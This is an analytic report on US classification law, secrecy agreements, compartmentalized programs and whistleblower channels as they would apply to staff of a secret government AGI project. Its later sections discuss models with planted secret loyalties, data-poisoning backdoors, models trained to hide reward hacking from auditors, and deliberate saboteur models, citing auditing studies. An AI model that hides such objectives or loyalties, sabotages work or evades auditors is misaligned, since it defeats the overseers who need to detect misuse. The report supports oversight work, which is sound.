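The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), still in force in August 2026, sets the rules on what the government may classify. An official with written authority to classify must make the decision and be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause. The information must also fall into one of eight categories and be owned, produced or controlled by the government. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the official must leave the information unclassified.

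Most frontier AI work would easily pass the subject-matter test. The categories include science and technology, cryptology, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, so an official could place a model that finds software flaws in several of them.

The control test is harder to meet because it excludes models that a company trains with its own money. But if the Pentagon pays the engineer's company to retrain such a model for military planning, officials can classify the new version because the company produced it for the government. They can also classify the results of a government agency's own tests on the original model, and the engineer might then need a clearance to see them.

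The order does not define "control", so a government lawyer might argue that officials who decide which customers get a model also control the information in it. That argument seems weak, because deciding who may use a product is different from having authority over what its makers know. A small government shareholding would be an even weaker basis for claiming control.

The order also bars officials from classifying basic research information that is "not clearly related to the national security". This would probably protect a general paper on why neural networks learn, but it would do less for research on making models better at hacking. The people who want research kept secret also decide whether its connection to national security is clear.

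Once the engineer is working on the contract, their own ideas can become secret. A contractor's employee who comes up with something they believe requires classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Officials can also classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal something sensitive. For example, the location of a data center, the number of chips in it and the date of a training run might each be public but together show the size of a secret project.

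An employee can challenge a classification, for instance because it breaks the order's ban on classifying information to hide lawbreaking, and can eventually appeal to an interagency panel, but this could take a long time. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), by ISOO, the office that oversees the classification system, reports a backlog of more than 1,200 appeals at the panel, including requests from the public. More than half reached the panel because an agency had missed a deadline.

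### Why the nuclear rules don't cover AI

A much stricter law governs nuclear weapons information. Congress continued the Manhattan Project's rigid controls in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to the history *Security Classification of Information*. The current act covers "Restricted Data", meaning information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy.

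Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, explain that information about atomic weapons or nuclear material is classified from the moment it is created, without any official having to decide, even if a student works it out without government help. A method for training language models isn't that kind of information, so the rule wouldn't cover it, even in a new Manhattan Project for AGI.

The act could still affect AI companies in a narrow way. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's instructions for building a nuclear bomb could be Restricted Data even if the model pieced them together from public sources. If a company published a model's weights and users could extract such instructions from them, the weights might also be Restricted Data. That would give the government power over what a model reveals about nuclear bombs, but not over AI research in general.

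Congress would have to pass a new law to create a "born secret" rule for AI. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, found no standing authority to classify private AI research, and thought the Defense Production Act was too weak a basis because it is meant to increase supplies. They support classifying dangerous research and see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, but warn that a similar law for AI would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Courts presume that government bans on publication are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

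The government faced a similar challenge in 1979, when it persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional. A judge would probably find it harder to see an immediate threat in a paper on training AI efficiently than in one on hydrogen bombs.

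The government can also restrict private research through patent law. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. In 1978 it ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device he had designed secret, then withdrew the order after protests. The House of Representatives produced a long report on such restrictions, *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). AI companies can mostly avoid these orders by keeping their methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them.

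### What the company signs

A classified contract first places secrecy obligations on the company. The standard clause for contracts that involve classified information is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.204-2 Security Requirements* (2021). It requires the company to follow the government's industrial security rules and to put similar terms in any subcontract that involves classified information. A separate form, DD Form 254, sets out the classification requirements for each contract. The revised Federal Acquisition Regulation (2026) renumbers the clause as 52.240-92.

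The government can change the classification after work has begun. If this raises the company's costs or affects other terms, the standard clause entitles the company to a contract adjustment. A version for research contracts with universities also lets a university ask to end the contract if it can't continue under the new restrictions. The standard clause doesn't give an AI company that option, so its engineers could join an unclassified project and find months later that their work had become secret.

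The company also needs a facility clearance, an official finding that it can be trusted with classified information. Federal regulations require the company to have a record of lawful conduct and to be free of excessive foreign ownership or influence. The second condition could be a problem for AI companies that have taken money from Gulf state investment funds. The company must also appoint a cleared security officer and a cleared official to run its insider threat program, so the engineer will have colleagues whose job is to watch for leaks.

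A company's facility clearance lasts until the government ends it. If the company can't or won't protect classified information, the government can revoke the clearance and make the company return or dispose of the material. The government can also suspend the company's eligibility for new classified contracts while deciding whether existing work may continue. Managers therefore have a strong commercial reason to take even weak security complaints about an employee seriously.

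### The engineer's clearance

The engineer applies for a personal clearance by filling in a long questionnaire. Lying on it is a crime. A company security officer checks that the answers are complete but may not share them within the company or use them for anything else. Some agencies also require a polygraph test.

Vetting continues after the government grants a clearance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020) introduced a requirement for all cleared contractor employees to report things such as foreign travel and contacts. Many AI researchers have relatives or former classmates abroad, so this could mean a lot of reports.

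An engineer can legally refuse to apply for a clearance but can't do the classified work without one, and the company may have no other job for them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting requirements*, the company must tell the government about any employee who no longer wants a clearance or access to classified information, and give the reason. If an engineer withdraws and says "I think this model will be used against Americans", that statement might end up in a government file.

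The same rules require the company to report "adverse information" about cleared employees, even after they leave. The company may not base these reports on rumor, but courts have held that it isn't liable for defamation over reports the rules require. This protection is reasonable because companies might otherwise hide signs of spying for fear of lawsuits, but it also makes it harder for an employee to fight a damaging report from a manager who wants revenge.

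### The lifetime promise

Before seeing any classified information, the engineer must sign the U.S. government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (Standard Form 312). This is a contract with the United States, so the company can't release the engineer from it. When the government revised the form in 2013, nearly 5 million people held clearances and had to sign it, according to the Federation of American Scientists post *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*.

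The engineer promises never to reveal classified information without first verifying that the recipient is authorized to receive it, or getting written permission from the responsible agency. The promise covers conversations and unmarked material as well as marked documents. If the engineer isn't sure whether something is classified, they must ask an authorized official before disclosing it to anyone unauthorized. Asking could alert the project's leaders that the engineer is thinking of disclosing something.

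These obligations last for life unless the government releases the engineer in writing. The secrets themselves may be declassified sooner, because officials must normally set a date no more than 25 years ahead, although they can later seek exemptions. Leaked information stays classified, so if a newspaper prints a classified test result, the engineer still may not confirm it.

Lifetime secrecy is reasonable for facts such as the location of a backup copy of the weights, but awkward for research know-how. An engineer who learns on a classified project that a training method fails will remember this at their next job. They can't explain why they are avoiding the method, and might have trouble proving that a later idea didn't come from the project.

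An engineer who refuses to sign the secrecy agreement gets no access, and the company must report the refusal. An engineer who signs and then breaks it can face anything from company discipline to the loss of their clearance and job. The government can also ask a court to block a disclosure, and can claim any money the engineer makes from revealing classified information.

When the engineer leaves, they acknowledge in writing that they have returned all classified material. They also agree to tell the FBI promptly if any unauthorized person tries to get classified information from them. Read literally, this duty covers a call from a reporter asking about the project.

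### Further agreements for each compartment

Standard Form 312 may be only the first of several agreements the engineer signs. If the work involves intelligence sources or methods, the engineer will probably also have to sign Form 4414, which covers a category called sensitive compartmented information. The Pentagon has a separate agreement for its special access programs, which have tighter controls than ordinary classified work. An engineer who joins several compartments may have to sign or initial a form for each.

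Some categories of information carry extra conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) describes a form for people with access to classified cryptographic information, who may have to acknowledge that they could face a polygraph test. They must also complete a debriefing within 90 days of no longer needing access. These conditions could apply to an engineer who trains a model to break codes.

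Refusing one of these agreements keeps the engineer out of that compartment but doesn't automatically cancel their clearance. However, a company that needs someone for a particular secret task may have little use for an engineer who won't sign. Form 4414 also binds for life and, unlike Standard Form 312, requires the engineer to submit certain writings to the government before showing them to outsiders.

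### Review of later writing

Under Form 4414, the engineer must submit for review any writing, including fiction, that contains compartmented information, is presented as containing it, or describes activities related to it. The government promises an answer within 30 working days. Some agencies have broader rules, so an engineer who moves between projects may have different duties to different reviewers.

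The Supreme Court approved this kind of review in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit anything he wrote about the agency. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a book about the fall of Saigon, without submitting it. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information. Snepp still lost, six to three, and had to hand over all his earnings from the book, about $140,000. The justices decided the case without hearing oral argument.

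Under the decision, a former engineer who published a book about poor management on an AGI project without first submitting it for review could lose everything the book earned, even if it revealed no secrets.

In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), five former officials and military personnel challenged the review systems at four agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency. They argued that the rules were vague, gave reviewers too much discretion and caused long delays. A federal appeals court relied on *Snepp* and ruled that the systems were reasonable overall. In 2022, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Authors can still ask a court to overturn a particular decision, but by then an article about a current controversy may be out of date.

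Reviewers are supposed to remove only secrets and leave criticism in, but political officials can interfere. In 2020 the career official who reviewed former national security adviser John Bolton's memoir concluded, after months of changes, that it contained no classified information. The White House then gave the manuscript to a political appointee, who disagreed. The career official later said, through her lawyer, that administration lawyers had pressed her to support their case against Bolton. A judge refused to block the book but thought it probably did contain classified information. The appointee may therefore have been right about some passages, but a second review by a political appointee was a poor way to decide what a critic of the president could publish.

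### Criminal exposure

An engineer who leaks faces the most serious risk under the Espionage Act of 1917. It forbids anyone who holds information "relating to the national defense" from willfully giving it to a person not entitled to receive it. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. Giving such information to a foreign government with intent to harm the United States can carry a life sentence or, in limited cases, the death penalty. Other laws punish removing classified documents without permission and revealing secrets about codes.

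The Espionage Act applies even to people who have never worked for a foreign power. In 1984 Samuel Morison, a Navy analyst, sent satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to a British defense magazine. He argued that the law was meant for spies, but an appeals court upheld his conviction. Employees of contractors face the same risk. Reality Winner, who worked for a National Security Agency contractor, gave journalists a report on Russian attempts to interfere in the 2016 election and was sentenced in 2018 to more than five years in prison.

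The act has no public-interest defense, as Daniel Ellsberg found at his 1973 trial for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. By his account, the judge wouldn't let him answer when his lawyer asked why he had copied them. The judge later dismissed the case because of government misconduct, so the jury never reached a verdict. Motive can still influence a prosecutor's choice of charges or a judge's sentence, but nobody can count on that.

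A defense for people who disclose secrets can be limited, and the case for limiting it is fairly strong for AI, because an engineer might misunderstand what they had seen and leaked weights can't be recalled. Canadian law has a limited defense for people permanently bound to secrecy who reveal certain secrets to expose a crime. They generally have to report internally first, then to an outside review body, and a court weighs the benefit of disclosure against the harm. Under a similar rule, an engineer whose warnings had gone unanswered might have a defense for handing over the relevant logs, but probably not for handing over the model.

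### What the mandatory whistleblower clause does

Since 2012, federal law has required government secrecy agreements to include a clause on whistleblowing. Under paragraph 10 of Standard Form 312, an engineer who signs the agreement keeps any existing rights under other laws to communicate with Congress, report wrongdoing to an inspector general or use any other whistleblower protection.

A paragraph in the agreement incorporates the relevant laws and gives them precedence over the agreement itself. If a manager claims that someone has "signed away" the right to complain, a lawyer with the right clearance could point to that paragraph and answer the threat in a few minutes.

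The clause doesn't create any new rights, though, so if no law protects a particular report, paragraph 10 won't either. The form mostly lists laws for federal employees and members of the armed forces, and names none of the main protections for contractors' employees. The clause still covers them through the phrase "any other whistleblower protection", but a company engineer wouldn't learn what they are from reading the form.

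The 2012 law also permits narrower wording for people outside government who take part in intelligence activities. Their agreements must at least make clear that they may give Congress or authorized executive officials information essential to reporting "a substantial violation of law". An engineer whose agreement contained only this wording couldn't rely on it to report gross waste or work that was reckless but legal.

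Even the broader clause fits AI risks imperfectly. Among other kinds of wrongdoing, it covers a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An engineer who finds that a model can disable a hospital's computers may well have evidence of such a danger. But even an expert who thinks there is a five percent chance that next year's model will escape human control might struggle to show that the danger is specific. Misuse is often easier to describe, because illegal surveillance violates the law whether or not anyone can estimate the damage.

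The clause also doesn't specify who may lawfully receive a classified report. Suppose the engineer wants to show a congressional aide evidence of illegal spying. Paragraph 10 preserves any right to communicate with Congress, but paragraph 3 still requires the engineer to verify that the aide is authorized to see the information. If the project's security office won't say whether the aide is authorized, or tells the official under suspicion that someone has asked, the engineer has no safe way to make the report. The clause preserves legal protections against retaliation, but a manager could still retaliate and dispute the legality afterward.

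### How a company confidentiality agreement differs

The engineer almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement when they joined the company, and it stays in force alongside the government's forms.

| | Company confidentiality agreement | Standard Form 312 | Form 4414 for compartmented information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce it | The company | The federal government | The federal government |
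| What it protects | Trade secrets and other business information | Classified information | Compartmented intelligence information |
| How long it lasts | Depends on the contract; often as long as a trade secret stays secret | For life, unless the government releases the signer | For life, unless the government releases the signer |
| Review of later writing | Depends on the contract | No general duty | Required for related writings |
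| Usual result of a breach | Dismissal or a lawsuit | Loss of clearance, a lawsuit or prosecution | Loss of access, a lawsuit or prosecution |

A company agreement can still frighten employees. In 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take away equity that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign exit agreements banning them from criticizing the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the reports. Employees can also go to prison for stealing trade secrets or passing them to a foreign government.

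But companies have less power to enforce silence than the government does. An employee who tells a reporter that their company ignores its safety rules may be sued, but usually commits no crime if they reveal no protected secrets. OpenAI's former employees could get the threats against them reported and reversed within days, partly because nobody could prosecute them for showing a reporter their exit documents. Someone whose complaint is classified can't go to the press in this way.

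Since 2016, federal law has also given employees immunity under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A recurring provision in federal spending laws bars agencies from contracting with companies that use confidentiality agreements to stop employees from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to authorized investigators.

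Neither rule lets anyone disclose classified information to an unauthorized person. Suppose the engineer has a company test showing that a model has a hidden loyalty to one official, and a classified log showing that the official has used it. The engineer could show the test to an ordinary employment lawyer in confidence, but showing the same lawyer the log could be a crime.

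## How dividing knowledge keeps insiders from recognizing misuse

If an engineer has both a test showing a model's hidden loyalty and a log showing that an official used it, the engineer knows that something is wrong. In a compartmented project, few people would have both. The tester and the keeper of the log would probably work in different compartments, and neither could lawfully tell the other what they had seen. Whistleblower laws can't help if neither of them knows there is anything to report.

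### How a compartment works

The Defense Department calls its compartmented programs special access programs, and intelligence agencies call theirs controlled access programs. Most controlled access programs are compartments or sub-compartments of Top Secret intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community*. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, only a few senior officials can create a special access program. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the information faces an exceptional threat and that the ordinary rules wouldn't protect it.

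Officials could probably make that finding about AGI easily. They could then divide the program further, since Pentagon programs may contain compartments, sub-compartments and projects, which FAS calls "SAPs within SAPs". One compartment might cover the training data, another the agencies that use the finished model, and another the legal opinions on what those agencies may do with it.

An engineer would typically enter one of these compartments as follows:

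1. A manager nominates the engineer and explains which task requires access.
2. An official responsible for the program checks the engineer's clearance and decides whether the need is real.
3. A security officer reads the engineer in, with a briefing and a signed agreement.
4. The engineer works in rooms and on computers approved for the compartment, and discusses it only with people on its access list.
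5. When the task ends, a security officer removes the engineer's access and reminds them that the duty of secrecy continues.

The nomination to join a compartment has to be based on a task that requires access. Checking whether the work is legal is a task for a lawyer or an inspector general, so an engineer who gave that reason would probably be refused. Some programs are also unacknowledged, meaning that their existence is secret, so people who haven't heard of them can't ask to join.

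Congress gets some information about these programs. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* requires the secretary of defense to report on them to the defense committees by March 1 each year, although the secretary can limit sensitive details to the committees' leaders. The Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2022 also requires intelligence agencies to report annually on their controlled access programs and list the compartments. Lawmakers can learn from these reports that a program exists and what it is for. But the agencies running the programs write the reports, so lawmakers would need another source to learn that an official was using a program for something else.

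### The security case, and the spies who got through

A single spy could give away the whole product of an AGI project. Suppose one in every 1,000 cleared people would steal a model's weights if they could. The chance that at least one person with access would steal them is about 18 percent if 200 people have access, and about 2 percent if 20 do. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, but shorter access lists would reduce the risk at any plausible rate.

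The case of Klaus Fuchs shows a limit of this protection. Fuchs was a German-born physicist and communist who came to the United States with a British scientific mission in 1943. The next year he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and worked on implosion, the method used to detonate the plutonium bomb. In 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of that bomb, and he didn't confess until 1950. A stricter access list would probably not have stopped him, because his job required most of the secrets he stole.

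David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos who also spied for the Soviets, did much narrower work than Fuchs and could offer only crude sketches and descriptions. Compartmentalization therefore limits the damage from people in peripheral jobs, but it is much less effective against a spy whose work is central to the project.

The case for compartments is also stronger for model weights than for legal information, because a thief could run a stolen model but would gain very little from learning which statute authorized its use. Project leaders could therefore guard the weights closely while letting many more staff know what the law permits. They may still prefer to keep legal opinions secret, since these can reveal secret operations or be embarrassing.

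### What someone has to know

To recognize misuse, an employee usually needs to know how developers trained the model, who is using it and for what purpose, and what legal authority the users have.

If a White House aide used the project's model to search for compromising material on judges, a data engineer might see that someone had added thousands of judges' financial disclosures to the training data, but that would also make sense for a legal research tool. A systems administrator might see the aide's account running long searches every night without knowing why. A lawyer might know that the program's authorization covers only foreign intelligence, but never see a search. The three would probably work out that something was wrong if they could talk to each other, but the need-to-know rule forbids it.

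Partial knowledge can also lead to false accusations. An employee who sees an official searching for an American's messages may assume the search is illegal, not knowing that a court approved it. Managers can then honestly reply that the employee doesn't know all the facts. But dishonest managers can give the same reply, and the employee can't tell whether it is true.

Some misuse is obvious from a single fact. If a manager tells an engineer to delete logs before an inspector arrives, the engineer can suspect misuse without reading a legal opinion. But officials who understood how compartments work could avoid giving such an order to anyone who would recognize what it meant.

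### A worked illustration

Dividing knowledge has a larger effect than it might seem, because the probabilities of seeing each relevant fact multiply. Suppose a project has 200 staff, and recognizing misuse requires knowing three facts: how the model was trained, who uses it for what, and under what authority. If each person sees each fact independently with probability 0.5, the chance that a given person sees all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so on average 25 of the 200 are fully informed.

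Suppose that stricter compartments reduce each person's chance of seeing each fact from 0.5 to 0.1. The chance of seeing all three falls to 0.001, and the expected number of fully informed people falls to 0.2. A fivefold drop in access to each fact therefore makes full knowledge 125 times rarer.

Most people who recognize misuse will keep quiet, out of fear or loyalty, or because they expect someone else to speak. Suppose each fully informed person reports the misuse with probability 0.05. If *N* is the number of staff and *p* is the probability that a staff member sees each of the three facts needed to recognize misuse, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − 0.05*p*³)<sup>*N*</sup>.

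| Staff | Probability of seeing each fact | Expected number who see all three | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 25 | 71% |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1% |

The rows with 20 staff represent a project in which AI has replaced the other 180 people. Even if the remaining staff have the more generous level of access, the chance of a report is only about 12 percent. An AGI project is more likely than most secret programs to shrink this way, since AI research is among the first work its leaders would want to automate.

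In the project with 200 staff and strict compartments, about 20 people would still know each fact. Someone would almost certainly know how the model was trained, someone would know who was using it, and someone would know the law. But there is only about an 18 percent chance that anyone would know all three.

These numbers are made up, and the assumption of independence is unrealistic. In a real project, senior people tend to have access to everything and junior people to very little. If ten senior people saw all three facts and each reported with probability 0.05, the chance of a report would be about 40 percent, even if everyone else knew very little. But the project's leaders would choose those ten people. If they chose for loyalty and each person's probability of reporting fell to 0.005, the chance of a report would be about 5 percent.

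### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, based its security on dividing knowledge into strict compartments. Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025) takes its title from Groves's memoir, where he wrote that each person understood their own part of the work, "that, and nothing more".

The rule worked for most of the workforce, which exceeded 100,000 people at the project's peak. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women adjusted dials on machines that separated uranium, and most of them did not learn what they were making until they heard about Hiroshima.

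The rule also hid dangers from the people closest to them. The physicist Richard Feynman later described how Emilio Segrè, a colleague from Los Alamos, visited Oak Ridge and found workers handling uranium solutions in ways that could have started a nuclear chain reaction. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb would need and had concluded that there was no danger. It didn't know that a much smaller amount could be dangerous in water, which slows neutrons and makes them more effective. The people at the plant acted out of ignorance rather than carelessness, because the Army had deliberately not told them how the bomb worked.

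Los Alamos was the exception, because its director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded a reluctant Groves to let scientists discuss one another's work, including at a weekly colloquium. The openness helped the project. Feynman recalled that a group of young soldiers running calculations there finished three problems in nine months, then nine in three months after he got permission to tell them what the calculations were for. Groves could fairly reply that the openness also helped Fuchs, who attended the colloquium.

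Objections to using the bomb came from people who understood what it was, as we would expect if knowledge makes dissent possible. The Franck Report of June 1945 came from seven scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where researchers had built the first nuclear reactor. They urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place, and predicted an arms race if the United States attacked Japan without warning. In July, 70 of the laboratory's scientists signed Leo Szilard's petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated surrender terms. Truman apparently did not see the petition before the attack on Hiroshima.

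Los Alamos fits the pattern less well. Its scientists knew the most about the bomb, but they organized much less dissent. They were racing to finish the weapon, while scientists at the Chicago laboratory had completed most of their war work and had time to think about what came next. Oppenheimer also persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate Szilard's petition at Los Alamos.

Even well-informed scientists lacked some of the facts. Oppenheimer, who sat on the panel that advised on using the bomb, later admitted that "we didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". The panel was judging whether an attack was necessary without the most relevant intelligence.

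Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the atomic bomb project because he feared a German bomb. He left when he learned, near the end of 1944, that Germany had abandoned its effort. By his own account, security officials asked him not to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so he cited personal reasons. Others who had joined out of the same fear lost a chance to learn that Germany had given up.

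All these scientists were dissenting from a policy rather than reporting misuse. Insiders would find illegal use of a secret program harder to recognize, because they would also need to understand the law.

### Warrantless surveillance after 2001

A closer precedent for misuse is the surveillance program that President George W. Bush authorized in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks. It let the NSA intercept certain international communications without a court order and included other activities that remained classified in 2009. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community, draws on interviews with about 200 people and shows that officials in different positions each lacked something they needed to judge the program.

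NSA staff knew what they were collecting. Michael Hayden, the agency's director, gathered 80 to 90 of them to explain what the president had authorized. But Hayden relied on the attorney general's signature as assurance that the program was legal. Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, told investigators that one reason to get the signature was to give the NSA this assurance.

The CIA analysts who wrote the threat assessments supporting each renewal had not at first been read into the program, so they didn't know what their work was for. After they finished, the CIA director's chief of staff added a paragraph, originally supplied by a senior White House official, about terrorists' ability and intention to attack again. The paragraph included a recommendation that the president authorize the surveillance.

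The legal analysis depended on John Yoo, the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel with access to the program until he left in May 2003. The office normally puts its opinions through rigorous peer review, but even Yoo's supervisor, Jay Bybee, never gained access and learned about Yoo's work on the program from the news. Gonzales told investigators that Bush personally decided whether to give access to anyone outside the program's operations, including Justice Department officials.

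Attorney General John Ashcroft was given access to the program, but he approved its first authorization that same day. He later wrote that he had been certifying the program based on a "misimpression" of some of its activities.

The White House chose Patrick Philbin to take over Yoo's role, and Philbin persuaded the vice president's counsel to give Jack Goldsmith, Bybee's replacement, access as well. They soon found that Yoo's opinions didn't accurately describe everything the NSA was doing. Yoo had also argued that the main surveillance law didn't restrict the president in wartime, but he hadn't mentioned a section that allows warrantless surveillance for only 15 days after Congress declares war. That section suggests Congress had considered wartime and set a limit.

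James Comey, the deputy attorney general, agreed with their concerns after he gained access to the program in early 2004. On March 11, Bush renewed it without the Justice Department's approval, and Comey, Goldsmith and FBI director Robert Mueller prepared to resign. On March 17, Bush agreed to change some activities and stop others that the department considered legally unsupported.

This is good evidence that access matters. The flaws had been in Yoo's opinions for about two years, and lawyers noticed them within months of getting access. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the White House's strict control over access had undermined the department's ability to do its job. The restrictions also kept out every lawyer responsible for terrorism prosecutions until mid-2004, so nobody with the right expertise was checking whether prosecutors had to disclose material from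 the program to defendants.

The case also shows the limits of access. Philbin and Goldsmith had considerable status and the attorney general's support, but they still needed a threat of mass resignation to get changes, and they didn't end warrantless surveillance. In May 2004 they completed a new opinion defending the modified program, and the public learned about the surveillance only when *The New York Times* reported it in December 2005. The NSA's inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse. The officials running the program may well have believed that it was legal, which is why it needed review by a second lawyer.

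### Loyalties hidden inside a model

The lawyers in the surveillance program at least had documents to read, but an AI model's purpose may not be written down anywhere a reviewer could find.

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups warns that models with a hidden loyalty to one person could pass it on when they help build their successors. If the government later gave such models roles in the military or the civil service, that person might be able to seize power even though everyone else had deployed the models in good faith. Forethought thinks senior people in an AI project are especially well placed to plant such a loyalty, because they have the authority to direct training and limit who examines the results.

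*A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) defines a model as having a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without users or auditors being told. A narrow loyalty might take effect only when the model sees a password, while a model with a broad one would look for opportunities in every conversation and use its own judgment about what to do.

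The agenda also describes a real case that resembles this, although it may have been an accident. In July 2025, people found that xAI's Grok 4 was consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it hadn't intended this and that the behavior came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Because Grok was a public product, many people could notice its odd behavior and discuss it with each other. A classified model would have far fewer users, and they might be in different compartments.

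Inspecting the training data might not reveal a planted loyalty. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of several sizes. The largest had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. But the number of documents needed stayed about the same as the models grew, so the malicious ones would be harder to find in a larger training set.

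Banerjee and Aarne therefore want several defenses used together. Developers should record what data they used and where it came from, protect the training computers with logs that nobody can alter, examine the finished model, and monitor it in use. The report is mainly about foreign attackers, but it includes insiders among the threats.

In a compartmented project, each of these defenses could belong to a different group. Data engineers would have the records, security officers the logs, and evaluators the model. An evaluator who noticed that a model was oddly protective of one official would want to know whether anyone had changed the training data. Without access to the records, the evaluator might be unable to pursue the suspicion. If that official controlled the access lists, asking to see the records could be dangerous.

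### What auditors can find

Anthropic has tested whether people can discover a model's hidden objective when they don't know what to look for. In early 2025, its researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For instance, the model might add chocolate to a recipe where it didn't belong because the scoring system favored recipes with chocolate. Four teams with different levels of access then investigated the model. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, direct questioning has had "mixed success" in such tests.

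Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic's researchers therefore had AI agents replay it, and reported the results in July 2025 in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. An agent working alone found the hidden objective 13 percent of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. Searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings were key to winning.

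The improvement from pooling is suggestive but only indirect evidence about compartments, because all the agents had the same access. Pooling helped mainly because individual agents fixated on their early guesses. Staff in different compartments have a worse problem, since each lacks information that the others have. The researchers had also used the same game to develop the agents, which may have inflated the scores.

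In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues recreated the model with an openly available one, but didn't repeat the contest between human teams. After they trained the new model to conceal its objective, automated questioning almost never got the model to reveal it. They did find a pattern of activity inside the model that appeared when it was exploiting the scoring system, but they weren't sure whether an auditing team would have understood the pattern.

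Later work suggests that deeper access to a model doesn't always help investigators. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including a secret loyalty. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool, which used a second AI to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58 percent without looking inside the model. Tools that examined the models' internal activity helped with some models, but one such tool reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent.

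These figures may overstate the investigator's ability. It knew there was something to find, and it could submit ten guesses and succeed if any of them was right. A real auditor wouldn't know that, and would have trouble accusing a senior official based on one guess in ten. But the investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have long since surpassed. Better investigators should find more, unless better models also become harder to investigate.

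A 2026 experiment by Lamerton and Roger, summarized in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, is closer to the worry about officials. They gave models narrow loyalties that made the models favor a particular actor under specific conditions. Auditors who had a realistic level of access and could only question the models from outside failed to tell them apart from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for.

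Reviewers can also miss evidence that is already in front of them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test of five models, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the system lost that evidence when it combined the notes into a summary. Its overall reports and scores clearly exposed only one saboteur. A human researcher who read some of the most suspicious transcripts identified all five models correctly within two hours.

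The same thing could easily happen in a government project. An inspector or a congressional committee might receive a summary of a model's passing test results, while the worrying transcripts stayed in a compartment they couldn't access. Reviewers would need the right to read the underlying records, and enough time and technical skill to do it.

None of these audits would catch an official who misused a perfectly obedient model. The evidence would be in the usage logs, but it would mean little to anyone who didn't also know what the user was legally allowed to do.

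## The lawful reporting channels staff would have today

Suppose an engineer on the project has a usage log showing that a senior official had the model compile files on political opponents, and knows that no law allows it. If the engineer and a coworker both gave the log to the same congressional committee, the law might protect only one of them. Whether the engineer can report safely depends on who employs them, which agency runs the project and who classified the log.

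### Federal employees

The main law for federal employees is the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which Congress strengthened in 2012. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is lawbreaking, abuse of authority, gross mismanagement or waste, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The files on political opponents would probably count as an abuse of authority even if the engineer couldn't name the law being broken.

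If the log is unclassified and no statute forbids its release, the engineer can show it to nearly anyone, including a reporter. If it is classified, the engineer can take it to an inspector general, an official designated by the agency head, or the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates reprisals against federal employees. The act also protects some classified reports to Congress, but not if an intelligence agency classified the information or if the information reveals intelligence sources and methods. The engineer could therefore take the log to a congressional committee if the Energy Department had classified it, but not if the NSA had.

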